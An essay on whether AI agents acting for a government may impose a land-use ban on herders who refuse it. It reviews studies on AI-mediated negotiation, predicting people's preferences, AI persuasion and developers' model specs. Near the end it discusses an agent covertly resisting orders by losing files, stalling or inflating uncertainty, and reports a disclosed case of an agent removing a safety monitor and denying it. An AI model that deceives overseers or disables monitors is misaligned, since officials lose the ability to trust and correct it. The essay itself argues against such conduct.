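Hypothetical agreement is better used to fill gaps in a real one. Suppose the herders have agreed to rest one slope for five years, and a fire then burns the grass on the next slope. The agent could work out which change they would probably accept, propose it, and let some of the animals back onto the rested slope for a week while they decide. It would be interpreting an agreement that the herders had made themselves.

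### Negotiating over streets in Montreal

In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied what happens when people with different needs try to agree about a place. They worked with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQIA2+ people and recent immigrants. Twelve of them rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 on inclusivity, accessibility, appearance and practicality, first alone and then in small discussion groups. In another task, 17 people ranked seven of the streets on each of 12 criteria. Mushkani and colleagues measured disagreement by how closely the ratings and rankings of different people and groups matched.

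Much of the disagreement came from differences in people's needs. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants rated one street 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users rated it 1. Discussion settled some factual disputes, such as whether a street had a ramp, but people whose values or experiences differed mostly still disagreed. Each demographic group in the ratings had only two members, so the study cannot show what wheelchair users or older people as a whole think. The study is still reasonable evidence that discussion helps most when people disagree about facts.

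Mushkani and colleagues then wrote a program to imitate negotiation. It averages the groups' ratings, gives more weight to the groups furthest from the average, and repeats the process. The plain average for one street's inclusivity was 2.067. After one round, the program had doubled the weight of the LGBTQIA2+ participants, who had given the highest rating, and its score rose to 2.224. The people who discussed the street together had settled on 2.6, so the program moved towards their result but did not get very close.

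In many other cases the program's score moved the wrong way. For the accessibility of another street, the average was 2.483, the program's score was 2.706 and the people's own agreed rating was 1. Across 28 comparisons, covering the first seven streets in the detailed results, the program's score was further from the people's rating than the plain average was in 16 and closer in 10. People discovered by talking that somebody had overlooked a ramp, which the program could not do because it only adjusts numbers.

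The program would help the herders in one respect. If it treated them and the people downstream as two groups, it would weight them equally after a single round, even if they had started at 2% and 98%. But this follows from the formula, and neither group would have agreed to it. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that simple bargaining methods wrongly assume that the parties have equal power. They suggest having language models represent each group in future negotiations, but have not yet tested this.

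### Local values that an AI should not follow

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that some of a community's values do not deserve a place in the decision, contrary to the assumption made so far. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that faithfully reflected these views could help officials collect bribes and encourage parents to hit their children.

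Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no local preference can change. An AI system should be competent, and it should pursue its task accurately, honestly and lawfully. Beyond that, it should adapt to local customs and to real differences in values. They argue that the standard is more than one culture's preference because people can check each part of it against something other than opinion. For example, a forecast is accurate if what it predicts happens.

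They are right that an AI system should not help with everything a community wants. But their floor doesn't clearly rule out some of their own examples. They report that hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a parent can ask for advice about it without anyone being dishonest. They could reply that a competent adviser would explain the harm to children, but whether competence requires this depends on which outcomes count as success. A standard based on human rights would deal with such cases more directly, although people would disagree about that standard too.

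Their argument does little to support the ministry's case against the herders. Kazeev and Phan list growth versus conservation among the legitimate differences in values that an AI system should respect, and a dispute between herding and flood control looks similar. Even if some of the herders' customs fell below the floor, that would not justify taking their pasture. If the herders' assembly excluded women, for instance, the ministry would have a reason to make sure women were heard, and possibly to reject the assembly's answer until they were, but not to answer for them.

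Kazeev and Phan also point out that a fair democratic process can produce bad norms. That is true, but a developer does not gain the authority to impose norms just because those norms are good.

### Many local authorities

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that alignment is the right goal. In their view, people in a society do not share a deeper objective that better information would reveal. People live together despite their differences because they have ways of resolving conflicts. Trying to align an AI system with everybody may therefore end with one group imposing its values on the others.

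Leibo and colleagues compare AI systems to online communities, where moderators enforce different rules in a comedy forum and a technical support forum. They discuss a future that includes decentralised post-training. In post-training, developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, and decentralising this stage would let many bodies do it for their own settings. In the basin, the herders' assembly could decide how an AI system behaves on the upper pastures, and councils downstream could decide how theirs plans flood defences.

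This would protect the herders more than representation in the ministry's model would, because their assembly could change the rules or switch its system off. Each side would at least have people who could answer for it. Conflicts could still arise, since water from the pastures would still run downhill. The two authorities would need a court, a treaty or a joint council to settle disputes over floods, and somebody would have to decide how much power each side has in that arrangement.

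Suppose instead that the ministry's agent had a perfect model of the herders and correctly predicted that they would accept a particular plan for rotating closures. The ministry would still have to ask them, because a model cannot give their permission, however well it represents their values. Similarly, a bank that could predict which payments its customers would approve could not make them without instructions, because the money belongs to the customers. Asking also lets the herders set conditions and hold the ministry to its promises.

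## Consent that AI collects, predicts or produces

The ministry still has to ask the herders, and asking 2,000 people properly has always been slow and expensive. An AI system could do much of that work. It could help the herders reach a decision and bargain over it, predict what they would say, or persuade them to say yes. Each of these can end with a report to the ministry that the herders agree. But if the system only predicted their answer, the herders haven't agreed to anything, and if it used skilled persuasion to get a yes, their agreement may not mean much.

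### Helping people decide

The best-known tool for helping groups decide is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new versions for them to rank.

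In the 2024 experiments, about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterward. The first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more. The machine uses predicted votes only to choose a draft, and people judge the result themselves.

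A system that searches for agreement may reach it through vague statements. Nearly everyone in the basin could accept that "grazing should be managed responsibly", but the herders would still not know whether they could keep the pasture. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's related objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI saves the mediator time, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

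Taiwan has used AI in larger discussions, including one about fraudulent online advertisements that Audrey Tang, its former digital minister, describes in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. The government invited 447 citizens to talk at 44 virtual tables, where AI systems transcribed the discussion and combined proposals. The final package won over 85% support, and legal amendments passed within months. Tang says that people asked alone tend to be for or against building something near them, while people in small groups move towards "maybe in my backyard, if". The herders might similarly agree to rest the steepest slopes if the ministry repaired the wells. But almost everyone dislikes fraudulent advertisements, so agreement was easier to reach than it would be in the basin.

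### Bargaining with every household

If bargaining cost nothing, the people downstream could offer the herders money and see whether they accepted. Economists who follow Ronald Coase have long seen the main obstacle as the cost of finding people, negotiating and enforcing the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI could remove most of that cost. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their circumstances and negotiates for them, and that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. Lawyers for all the herders at $10,000 each would cost $20 million, nearly seven times the ban's yearly net benefit. If representing each herder cost only a few dollars, the ministry could no longer cite expense, its best excuse for not negotiating.

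Easier negotiation would also allow different terms for different people. One family might want fodder, another a place in town for a teenager, and a third might refuse everything. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also expects AI agents to dramatically reduce the cost of making deals, though it notes that users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort the agent saves them.

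To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately names the least they would accept, software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same price. Krier says that members would gain nothing by exaggerating, but this is true only if no member's own answer sets the price that member receives. Suppose the ministry needs 500 of the 2,000 herders to give up grazing, and pays the 500 who ask for least the amount that the next herder asked for. None of them can raise their own payment by exaggerating, unless they collude. But a full ban needs all 2,000 herders, so the highest request sets the price, and whoever makes it can block the deal for everyone else by asking for too much.

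Krier would also charge people a percentage of the price they name, or make a group that vetoes a plan compensate others for what they lose from the veto. Either rule could ruin the herders. Without the ban, the people downstream forgo $6 million a year, or $3,000 for each herder, which is more than a herder earns. Making the herders pay that amount would amount to giving the pasture to the people downstream before the bargaining began. Krier accepts that someone must decide who starts with which rights, and leaves that decision to existing law and democratic politics.

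Poverty can distort the bargain even if the herders start with the right to the pasture. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory to get cash now. A herder who needs $600 for fodder after a hard winter might accept $3,000 to leave the pasture for good, although that replaces only two years of lost income. A better AI agent could get a higher price, but the herder would still be selling to feed hungry animals. A loan for fodder, available whether or not the herder signs, would help more.

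The two sides may also have unequal agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for employees at the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Among the 69 participants, those with stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker models did not notice that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested bargaining in supply chains, found that unsafe agreements came mostly from weaker models. A model's developer also affected how the two sides divided the gains, sometimes more than the model's capability did.

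*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a basic agent for everybody and certificates that let people deal only with agents of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Even a capable agent may serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside its user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. For example, a company that hopes to sell software to the ministry has little reason to give the herders an agent that outperforms the ministry's.

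### Predicting what people would say

An AI agent that bargains on a herder's behalf has to predict what the herder wants. If its predictions are good, the ministry may question whether it still needs to consult the herders themselves.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI representatives that interview a person and then speak for them in a group discussion. In random order, 746 US participants each took part in three processes for dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

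Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 with a representative and 6.1 with the single system. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part directly, and on a fairness questionnaire they closed 82%. Most participants thought their representative was accurate, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

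The results are encouraging for a discussion of budgets, but nobody in the study stood to lose a livelihood, and nobody tried a discussion with other humans. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or used certain companies' models. A herder who told an agent to be brief and polite would therefore have less influence than one who told it to be stubborn. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

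How well a model predicts a person depends mostly on the information it has about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, a model given only people's demographic details matched 60.4% of their survey answers, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. When given the interviews and other survey answers, it matched 72.8%. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. But in games with real money, none of these simulations predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. An offer for the pasture also involves real money, so the survey results may overstate how well the method would predict people's responses to it.

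Predictions are often worse for people like the herders. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of individual Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their models' answers was only 0.20, and the models were more accurate for richer and better-educated people. Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys together reduced the accuracy gaps by income and education until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people themselves answered. Thorough interviews may therefore solve much of this problem, at least for English speakers in the United States.

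Without interviews, models still misjudge groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models with an international survey on questions such as happiness and trust. On scales where 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.83 for closeness to each group's answers but 0.06 for reproducing which groups differed from each other. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of its error, and that simulations of racial groups were the least trustworthy. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 poorly predicted what poorer and less-educated Chinese people thought of capitalism, though another Chinese model, Qwen2.5, did better.

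Even a fairly accurate model would mislead the ministry about who is willing to leave. Suppose it predicts each herder's answer correctly 90% of the time. It would label as willing 270 of the 300 herders who do not refuse and 170 of the 1,700 who do. So 39% of the herders it lists as willing would refuse. Better predictions would probably require long interviews with all 2,000 herders, and the ministry could use those interviews to ask them whether they are willing to leave.

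### Why a perfect prediction is not agreement

Even a model that always predicted the herders' answer correctly could not give permission for them, just as a bank cannot make a payment merely because it expects the customer to approve. If a prediction were enough, the ministry would decide when the herders had agreed and on what terms.

People's answers can also depend on how they are asked. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion, and by 13.9 when a representative did. The herders may have no settled answer about the pasture until they have talked about it. A perfect predictor would also have forecast that reluctant Tibetan households would sign after a dozen home visits, even though they were not free to refuse.

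Delegation is different because the permission comes from the herder. A herder could tell an AI agent to accept any offer above $600 for leaving one slope ungrazed for a season, much as an investor tells a broker to sell at a certain price. The instruction should have limits and an end date, and only the herder should be able to agree to give up the pasture permanently.

### Persuading people to say yes

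An AI system that can predict which approach will win consent can also use that approach. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

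AI also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to give money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. People were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

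If AI worked equally well on the herders, 816 of the 1,700 who refuse would change their minds. Together with the other 300, they would make up 56% of the herders. Real herders would probably be much harder to persuade, because they know the pasture and have far more to lose than survey participants do. The effect also fades, and the herders might have sold their animals by the time it does. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

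Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a broader measure showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

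One reason was that the subject rarely came up, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Those who did changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about the ministry's negotiator, which would talk to herders about the plan itself. If the herders also asked it about the weather and the grass, it would have a chance to persuade them every morning. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it if the ministry let them.

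### Honest argument and worthless agreement

The ministry may argue for its plan, just as a seller may praise a house. If the flats are dry and the school is good, the herders are better off knowing it, and being persuaded by those facts does not invalidate their consent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if what it tells them is accurate.

A lie about something that matters to the decision makes a herder's consent worthless, because the herder has agreed to a different plan from the one the ministry will carry out. Hiding an important fact can do the same. Consent is harder to judge when the agent makes only true claims, but all on one side and faster than anyone can check them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A herder who gives in after hearing that many may have learned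 a great deal or may just have run out of replies.

One useful test is whether the ministry could openly explain how its agent is trying to persuade people. An agent that shows herders the flood records can tell them why without becoming less persuasive. But an agent might also work out from a herder's messages that he is afraid for a sick daughter, and mention the town's hospital whenever he hesitates. The hospital is a real reason to move, but he would probably be angry to learn how the agent had used his fear. Another test is whether he would still agree after talking with an equally skilled adviser who argued the other side.

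Even honest persuasion can make agreement less informative. If the agent could persuade the herders to accept bad plans as often as good ones, their agreement might still be valid permission, but the ministry could not use it to check its forecasts.

### When a yes should count

Consent the herders reach with AI's help should count if they have their own adviser, know whose agent they are talking to, have enough time and can refuse without penalty.

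The herders' assembly should be able to choose the adviser, read its instructions and replace it. Public money could pay for it, as it pays for public defenders, from a budget the ministry cannot cut. People with weaker agents in Anthropic's market did not notice the disadvantage, so the herders cannot rely on their own impression of how good their adviser is. Before they use it, an independent body should test it against the ministry's agent in practice negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends similar tests before anyone delegates a deal. The herders should also be able to consult a person, since some will not want to discuss family graves with software.

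The ministry's agent should begin every conversation by telling the herder that it works for the ministry, what result the ministry wants and whether officials will see the herder's answers. Disclosure alone gives limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. But a herder who knows whose agent is speaking knows when to consult the adviser. Saved transcripts would also let a court check what the agent claimed.

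Because persuasion fades, the ministry should ask twice before it closes a pasture permanently. A yes would take effect only if the herder repeated it a year later, after several months without contact from the ministry's agent. A herder convinced by good reasons would probably still agree, while one overwhelmed by the agent might not. Waiting would cost each person downstream $60. For resting a single slope for a season, a wait of only a few weeks would be enough.

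A herder who refuses must keep the same pasture, permit and clinic, which rules out Krier's charges for naming a high price or blocking a deal. Officials should not know who refused. The herders' adviser could collect the answers and pass on only the total, although a unanimous result would still reveal everyone's answer. The ministry should then have to wait several years before asking about the same plan again, unless the herders invite a new offer, because an AI agent could otherwise ask them every day.

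## What the AI agent should do

Suppose the herders have had their own adviser and enough time to decide, nobody has threatened them, and 1,700 of them still refuse. The ministry then orders its AI agent to go ahead with the grazing ban. The three main views are that the agent should obey any lawful order, that it should act only on terms the affected people could accept, and that it should do whatever would most improve welfare.

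### Obedience, acceptable terms and welfare

The first argument for obedience is that nobody in the basin chose the agent to make policy. Voters can remove the minister, and herders can take the ministry to court. An agent that blocks a lawful ban also imposes its judgment on people who can't vote it out, including the 70,000 downstream who want the ban. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that civil servants should object to orders they think are wrong but carry them out conscientiously if their superior insists, because government would otherwise fall apart.

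However, a lawful order can still be terrible. South Africa's government broke no South African law when it removed about 60,000 people from District Six, a racially mixed neighbourhood of Cape Town that it had reserved for white people in 1966. Obeying lawful orders is easiest to defend where the people who lose out from them can vote, sue and speak freely.

The herders did not hire the agent, so the ministry's instructions alone cannot justify what the agent does to them. If the ministry has no right to close the pasture, neither does its agent, just as a landlord who has no right to evict a tenant does not gain one by hiring somebody else to change the locks. This is the best argument for the contractualist view that the agent should act only on terms the affected people could accept. But the people downstream never accepted the floods, so leaving the pasture open also needs a justification.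 And if the agent decides for itself which terms people "could" accept, it is still imposing its own judgment.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* offers a way to protect people's choices without asking what they could accept. It argues that an AI system that serves only what people want will gradually leave them with fewer options, because it also influences what they want. In a simple simulation, a person chose among four actions that were equally good in the long run, while an AI system suggested one of them and slightly raised its value. These increases were tiny compared with the random changes in value, but after 10,000 steps the person almost always chose the suggested action. The paper proposes scoring each affected person's remaining options separately from welfare, and penalising any action that removes options. The grazing ban would score badly because it removes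 the main option of 2,000 people.

The separate score for options is meant to stop a large gain downstream from outweighing the herders' options. A commenter objected that people value having options, so an AI system that learned human values properly would protect them anyway. Such a system would protect them to some extent, but if it treated options as just one value among many, a large enough gain could still outweigh them.

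The welfare view avoids the worst results of the other two views. An obedient agent would help to clear District Six, and an agent that needed everyone's acceptance might leave a valley to flood. But an agent that maximised welfare would first have to choose how to measure it, which is a large part of choosing the policy. Whether the grazing ban passes, for example, depends on the measure.

The agent could also make the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose that 50 basins use the same agent, and there is a 20% chance that a flaw in its flood model makes the ban harmful in all of them. If each ban gains $3 million a year when it works and loses $9 million when it is harmful, imposing all 50 at once is worth $30 million a year on average. Trying one ban for a year, and imposing the others only if it works, is worth an average of $120 million a year from the second year onwards, provided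 that the trial's result is clear and the ministry can reverse the ban. So even a utilitarian should want agents that start small and wait for people to check the results. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare similarly argued that people usually do more good by following sound general rules than by calculating each time.

It seems best to combine parts of all three views. Lawful principals should choose the policy, and the agent should tell them honestly how the policy would affect everyone's welfare. But the agent should not itself take away people's livelihoods unless they have agreed or the ministry has met the conditions for overriding them.

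### Aligned with whom?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, but people want different things. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals fit its operator's, even if it harms other people, and socially aligned if its goals fit society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

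In one example, Ted leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. It fails at direct alignment because Ted wanted to prevent discrimination. In another example, Mark builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is polarising politics, and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants but harms other people.

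If the ministry understands what the ban would do to the herders and wants it anyway, an agent that imposes it is directly aligned with the ministry. Better engineering cannot remove the conflict with the herders. Korinek and Balwit conclude that such conflicts need governance, meaning laws, social norms and other outside pressures on whoever operates the system. They also accept that ideal social alignment is unattainable, because nobody can rank every outcome for a whole society. In practice, an AI system can follow only the more limited set of judgments that society can make.

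Social alignment would still not give the herders a veto, because a society could count their welfare in full and then approve the ban. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, addresses their complaint more directly by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. In LaCroix's account, a fully transparent system with an accurate goal can still be misaligned if it serves one group at another's expense. LaCroix counts the people a system affects as possible principals and wants institutions through which they can contest its goals. For the herders, that would mean a court or assembly that could change the agent's instructions, which would help them more than a kinder agent would.

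### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, which puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers, who build products with the models, and then instructions from users. The company reasons that if its models followed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. OpenAI therefore rejects the welfare view and comes close to obedience, within limits.

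OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, but they should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

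*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". A model may point out something a user could later regret, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. The same principle would forbid the agent to treat a forecast that the herders will agree to the grazing ban as their agreement. But OpenAI wrote the passage about the people who instruct a model, and the herders do not instruct the agent.

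OpenAI also changed its rule on side effects. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to prefer methods that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to the user and to "non-users". This was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override, but in the 2026 version it is a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

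For the herders, the change may matter less than it seems to, because losing the pasture is what the ministry ordered, not a side effect of the grazing ban. The principle would help more with harms nobody ordered, such as a new fence that cuts off a neighbouring valley from its spring. A ministry in a hurry could tell the agent not to worry about such harms.

People who are neither users nor developers have some protection. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI defines care to include attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm to include accounting for foreseeable consequences. The 2025 version also lets a model consider third parties' preferences when it interprets an instruction. That helps if the ministry's order is vague, but not if the order is to cancel 2,000 people's access to the pasture. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook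 around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

The firmest limits are OpenAI's "red lines". The company promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or exclusion that is "targeted or scaled". Mowshowitz says these have not changed. A grazing ban to prevent floods is probably not persecution, but someone could argue that removing 2,000 people from their land is "scaled" exclusion. The red lines would protect the herders only if OpenAI interpreted the phrase that way.

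Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with outsiders. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, partly because such attempts used to need many people's cooperation, and AI could replace those people. Replacing hundreds of officials with one agent removes a similar check on evictions, though an eviction is not usually a seizure of power.

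Outsiders have little say in writing these rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the points where they disagreed. That is better than asking nobody, but a worldwide survey of that size is unlikely to include many people whom an AI agent might remove from their land. The developers of other leading models also publish such documents, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance for writing them.

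### From a warning to a refusal

An agent that doubts a plan has several options besides obeying or refusing. The table lists them from least to most intrusive.

| Step | In the pasture case |
|---|---|
| Report who loses, and how much | Each herder would lose 75% of their income so that each person downstream could gain 1% |
| Flag missing consent | 1,700 of the 2,000 herders refuse |
| Offer a voluntary or reversible version | Flats for herders who want them, and rotating closures |
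| Run a pilot | Close one slope for a year, with the agreement of the herders who use it |
| Pause for a human decision | Cancel no permits until a named official approves and the appeals are over |
| Decline openly | Tell the ministry that the agent will not cancel the permits, and why |

The agent should always report the losses and flag missing consent, because this takes no decision away from the ministry. Weber's civil servant would do the same. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 2026 version also calls for models to flag disagreements with decisions. The main risk is that officials stop reading the warnings, so the agent should put the herders' loss next to the $3 million net gain at the top of its report, instead of in an appendix.

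An agent that proposes a gentler plan should present it alongside the plan the ministry asked for. If the agent quietly replaced the full ban with rotating closures, it would be making the choice for the ministry. A pilot is more intrusive because the herders on the test slope lose grazing, so they should agree to it first and receive compensation. The pilot could then show how the grass and floods respond. It would show much less about how people who refused would cope in town, because every participant would have volunteered.

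Pausing works only if a human then makes a real decision. In the 2025 version, OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm too many trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. An official who had to approve 2,000 separate cancellations would probably do the same. It would be better to give the official one well-prepared decision, with the herders' objections attached. Without judging whether the ban is fair, the agent can also check some of the conditions for an override, such as whether a court has heard the appeals and whether the ministry has set aside money for new livelihoods. Because an indefinite pause amounts to a refusal, the agent should tell the ministry exactly what would let it resume.

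If the agent declines, the ministry can still use other means. If cancelling a herder's access takes a clerk 20 minutes, 2,000 cancellations take about 670 hours, or roughly a month for four clerks. The agent's refusal would delay the ban without stopping it. It would also restore a little of the check that automation removes, because four people would have to decide whether they were willing to carry out the ban.

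But if most governments depend on AI systems from a few companies, and all of those systems refuse the same task, the refusal could amount to a veto over policy. An agent should therefore refuse as little of its work as possible. For example, it might refuse to cancel the permits but continue to forecast floods and pay pensions. Developers should publish the grounds for refusal in advance, so that governments and citizens can debate them before a case arises.

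### Why not act in secret?

An agent could also resist the ban covertly by losing files, working slowly or exaggerating the uncertainty in its flood forecasts. People in Tanzania limited the harm of villagization partly by stalling, so one can reasonably ask why an AI agent shouldn't do the same.

The Tanzanians who stalled were protecting their own homes and could not safely object in public. An AI agent has no home to lose and nobody can jail it, so it has much less reason to hide its refusal. The best argument for secrecy is that the ministry could replace the agent with a more obedient system. But an agent that deceives officials whenever it feels sure it is right will also deceive them when it is wrong, and they will have no way to tell the difference. They could not trust its flood warnings either, so the people downstream, whose safety depends on those warnings, could hardly accept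 such an agent.

Carrying out the plan covertly is just as bad. The agent might tell herders that the closure is temporary, cut their quotas a little every week until nobody can make a living, or start the ban without telling the ministry. Each method keeps people from contesting the decision in time, and an agent that obeys its principals must not hide a policy from them.

Some utilitarians disagree. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), accepted that it could occasionally be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams mocked this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", because it suited colonial officials who thought they knew better than the people they governed. Most utilitarians would still have a practical reason to rule out secret action by AI agents, since thousands of copies of an agent might make the same mistake before anyone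 noticed.

Secret action by agents is already a practical problem. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a case in October 2026 in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and later denied it.

### Four versions of the pasture case

Suppose first that the agent only advises an elected ministry whose decisions a court can block. It should report the herders' losses, point out that the herders refuse, and explain why rotating closures may be better. If the minister still wants the full ban, the agent can help draft it, because the minister has to defend the decision and a judge can block it. The agent should not help the ministry hide the herders' losses from that judge. Refusing to draft the ban would give the agent's opinion more weight than an adviser's should have.

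The agent's duties are very different if it carries out the plan for a government that jails people who object. The herders' signatures would then not show consent, and no independent court could correct a mistake. The agent should decline to cancel permits, to assign families to lorries or to draw up a list of objectors. OpenAI's rule against persecution clearly covers the list. It less clearly covers cancelling the permits, since the government could present that as ordinary land management and leave the arrests to the police. But the cancellations and the arrests are parts of the same policy, and an agent that knows about the arrests should treat them that way.

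The agent should keep sending flood warnings and medical supplies, which help people without helping the eviction. It is harder to say whether it should tell journalists about the arrests. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. An agent can misread a situation, and someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent official. But staying silent helps a government that jails its critics. The safest compromise is for the agent to state its reasons to whoever gave the order. The developer, which can investigate, should then decide whether to keep the government as a customer. Developers should also decide in advance which governments may use their agents for evictions, since a model that has seen only the ministry's files cannot judge this well.

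When the ministry uses the agent as a negotiator, the agent's main duty is to report the herders' answers accurately. It may argue openly for the ban, but it must not count a hesitant reply as a yes, and it should decline any order to hide important facts from the herders. The ministry should judge the agent by the accuracy of its reports, not by the number of signatures it collects. An independent body could check this accuracy by asking 30 randomly chosen herders whether the agent had recorded their answers correctly. If the agent had misreported 10% of all answers, the check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

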